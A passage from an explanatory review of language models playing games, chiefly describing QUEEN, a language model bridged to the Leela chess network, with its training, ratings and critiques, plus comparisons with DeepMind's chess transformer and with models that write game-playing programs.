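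The evidence for transfer to other games is weaker. Zhang and colleagues tested their model against a random player in three games it had not practised, and its average score rose from 65% to 73%. The whole increase came from the prisoner's dilemma, where its score rose from 37% to 60%, which it could have achieved just by betraying the other player more often. In the other two games, one score rose by four points and the other fell by four, which could easily be chance.

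### QUEEN, a language model with a chess network inside

Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026), in *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, connected a language model to a network that already played chess very well, instead of teaching the language model chess from text and rewards. The resulting model, QUEEN, has about four billion parameters and writes an analysis of the position along with its move.

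QUEEN's chess network comes from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) describes the engine as similar to AlphaZero, combining a policy network with a search. QUEEN uses only the network. Its other component is SmolLM3-3B, a small general language model with little or no chess training.

A bridge of 16 additional blocks, with about 470 million parameters, connects the two. Each block lets the language model use the numbers that Leela computes for the 64 squares at one stage of its processing. Before writing each token, QUEEN can therefore use Leela's internal description of the whole board, not just its preferred move.

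#### How they trained it

At first, the language model could not interpret those numbers. Bhaskar and colleagues kept the weights of both networks fixed and trained the bridge on questions whose answers a program could check. The first questions were about where the pieces stood, and the next were about legal moves, captures and checks. Later questions covered the same things for the position after a given sequence of up to eight moves. By the end, the model answered at least 96% of each kind correctly.

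The researchers then had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol write analyses of 15,000 positions, and removed those that recommended an illegal move or a serious mistake. QUEEN learned the style from the remaining 8,600 or so. At this stage it had a rating of 1782 and still sometimes recommended illegal moves.

Seven rounds of improvement followed, each starting from about 400,000 positions. For each position, the model proposed three moves and analysed the three resulting positions. If one of those analyses contained a mistake, the program started again from that position. Otherwise, another language model merged the three analyses into one for the original position. Stockfish checked whether the new main line was better than QUEEN's original one, and the researchers discarded the analysis if it wasn't. QUEEN then trained on the remaining analyses.

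This resembles AlphaZero's training, except that the search produces a written explanation instead of a set of visit counts.

#### The ratings

Each player in the comparison played four games against each of eight engines, and Bhaskar and colleagues placed the results on the Lichess rating scale. Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo* (2026) also quotes the paper's rating for the Leela network alone.

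| Player | Rating |
|---|---|
| Leela network alone, no search | 2987 |
| Median grandmaster on Lichess | 2730 |
| QUEEN | 2697 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high reasoning | 2201 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high reasoning | 2071 |
| QUEEN before the seven rounds | 1782 |
| The same stage without Leela | 514 |

With 32 games per player, QUEEN's rating could be off by about 160 points either way, or somewhat less if many games were drawn. Its lead over the two frontier models is much larger than this margin, but the comparison did not include Gemini 4 or GPT-6 Astra. The rating gap between QUEEN and Leela suggests that Leela's network alone would score about 84% against QUEEN.

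Bhaskar and colleagues got the 514 by removing Leela and giving the language model a written list of the pieces instead, with the same questions and sample analyses. They did this before the seven rounds, so the fair comparison is with 1782. Novaknown subtracts 514 from the final 2697, so the loss of 2,183 points it reports mixes two stages of training.

The paper also gives a rating of 514 to another model that lost all 32 games. The weakest of the eight engines is rated 1978, so even a player rated 1400 would expect to score only about a third of a point across all 32 games. The rating therefore shows only that the model lost every game, not how weak it was. A separate test on 1,000 tactical puzzles is more informative. The model's first move avoided a serious mistake in 73.9% of the puzzles with Leela and 9.7% without.

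#### Where the skill lies

Most of QUEEN's knowledge of good moves appears to come from Leela, a near-superhuman chess network, but the model could not use Leela without the questions about the board. When Bhaskar and colleagues kept Leela and skipped those questions, the rating was again 514, and the model avoided a mistake in only 1.3% of the puzzles.

The seven rounds then added 915 points. The paper describes changes to the language model and the bridge in those rounds, but none to Leela, so this part of the improvement must come from better use of what Leela already computed, with Stockfish helping to select the lessons.

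Bhaskar and colleagues argue that QUEEN does more than copy Leela's moves. They tested it on 1,000 positions with at least five moves of nearly equal value, and QUEEN chose Leela's top move in 46.2% of them. However, an imperfect copy would also differ from Leela most often where several moves are about equally good. Choosing at random among five good moves would match Leela about 20% of the time, so Leela's influence is still strong.

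Bhaskar and colleagues didn't train a version without Leela through all seven rounds because generating the training data was expensive. Nobody therefore knows how strong a language model would become on its own with the same training.

Strong moves also didn't guarantee sound explanations. GPT-5.6 Sol judged how well explanations used chess concepts, giving QUEEN 2.76 out of 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro 3.30 and itself 3.61. In one published example, QUEEN recommends a reasonable queen move but says a black knight on f8 is still on its starting square, although Black's knights start on b8 and g8.

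### A transformer trained only on chess

The chess network that Ruoss and colleagues built at Google DeepMind in 2024 shows that the architecture of current language models is not the obstacle to matching a specialised policy. The network is a transformer, as those models are, but it was not trained on ordinary language. It has at most 270 million parameters, which makes it much smaller than QUEEN.

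The network learned to predict Stockfish's evaluations of chess moves. Stockfish evaluated the legal moves in positions from 10 million games, which produced about 15 billion training examples. To choose a move, a program uses the network to predict the value of every legal move and plays the highest, without searching through later positions. With this method, the network reached the Lichess ratings mentioned earlier, 2895 against humans and 2299 against bots.

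ChessArena's Qwen3-8B-Chess was trained on 56,000 positions, while the DeepMind network had roughly 270,000 times as many examples. The DeepMind network also used all its capacity for one game and received a value for every legal move, whereas the language model received a single reward for a whole reply. These differences could explain much of the gap between them. But the DeepMind network can't explain a move, follow an instruction or play any other game, so its success doesn't show that a general model could reach the same level and keep its other skills.

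### Models that write the player

A language model can also write a program that plays the game, as the Minecraft agents did to control their characters. Liu, Yu and colleagues cite *Foundation Model Self-Play* (2025), by Dharna, Lu and Clune, in which language models evolve such programs through competition instead of choosing the moves themselves.

Having a language model write a game-playing program is outside tool-free play because the program chooses the moves. The program can search thousands of positions, mask illegal moves and run without the model once it is finished. Its results measure how well the model designs and debugs a player, which may have little to do with how well the model would choose moves from a prompt. Bots written by people are the natural opponents for such a program, since their authors could also build in search and test their work before the match.
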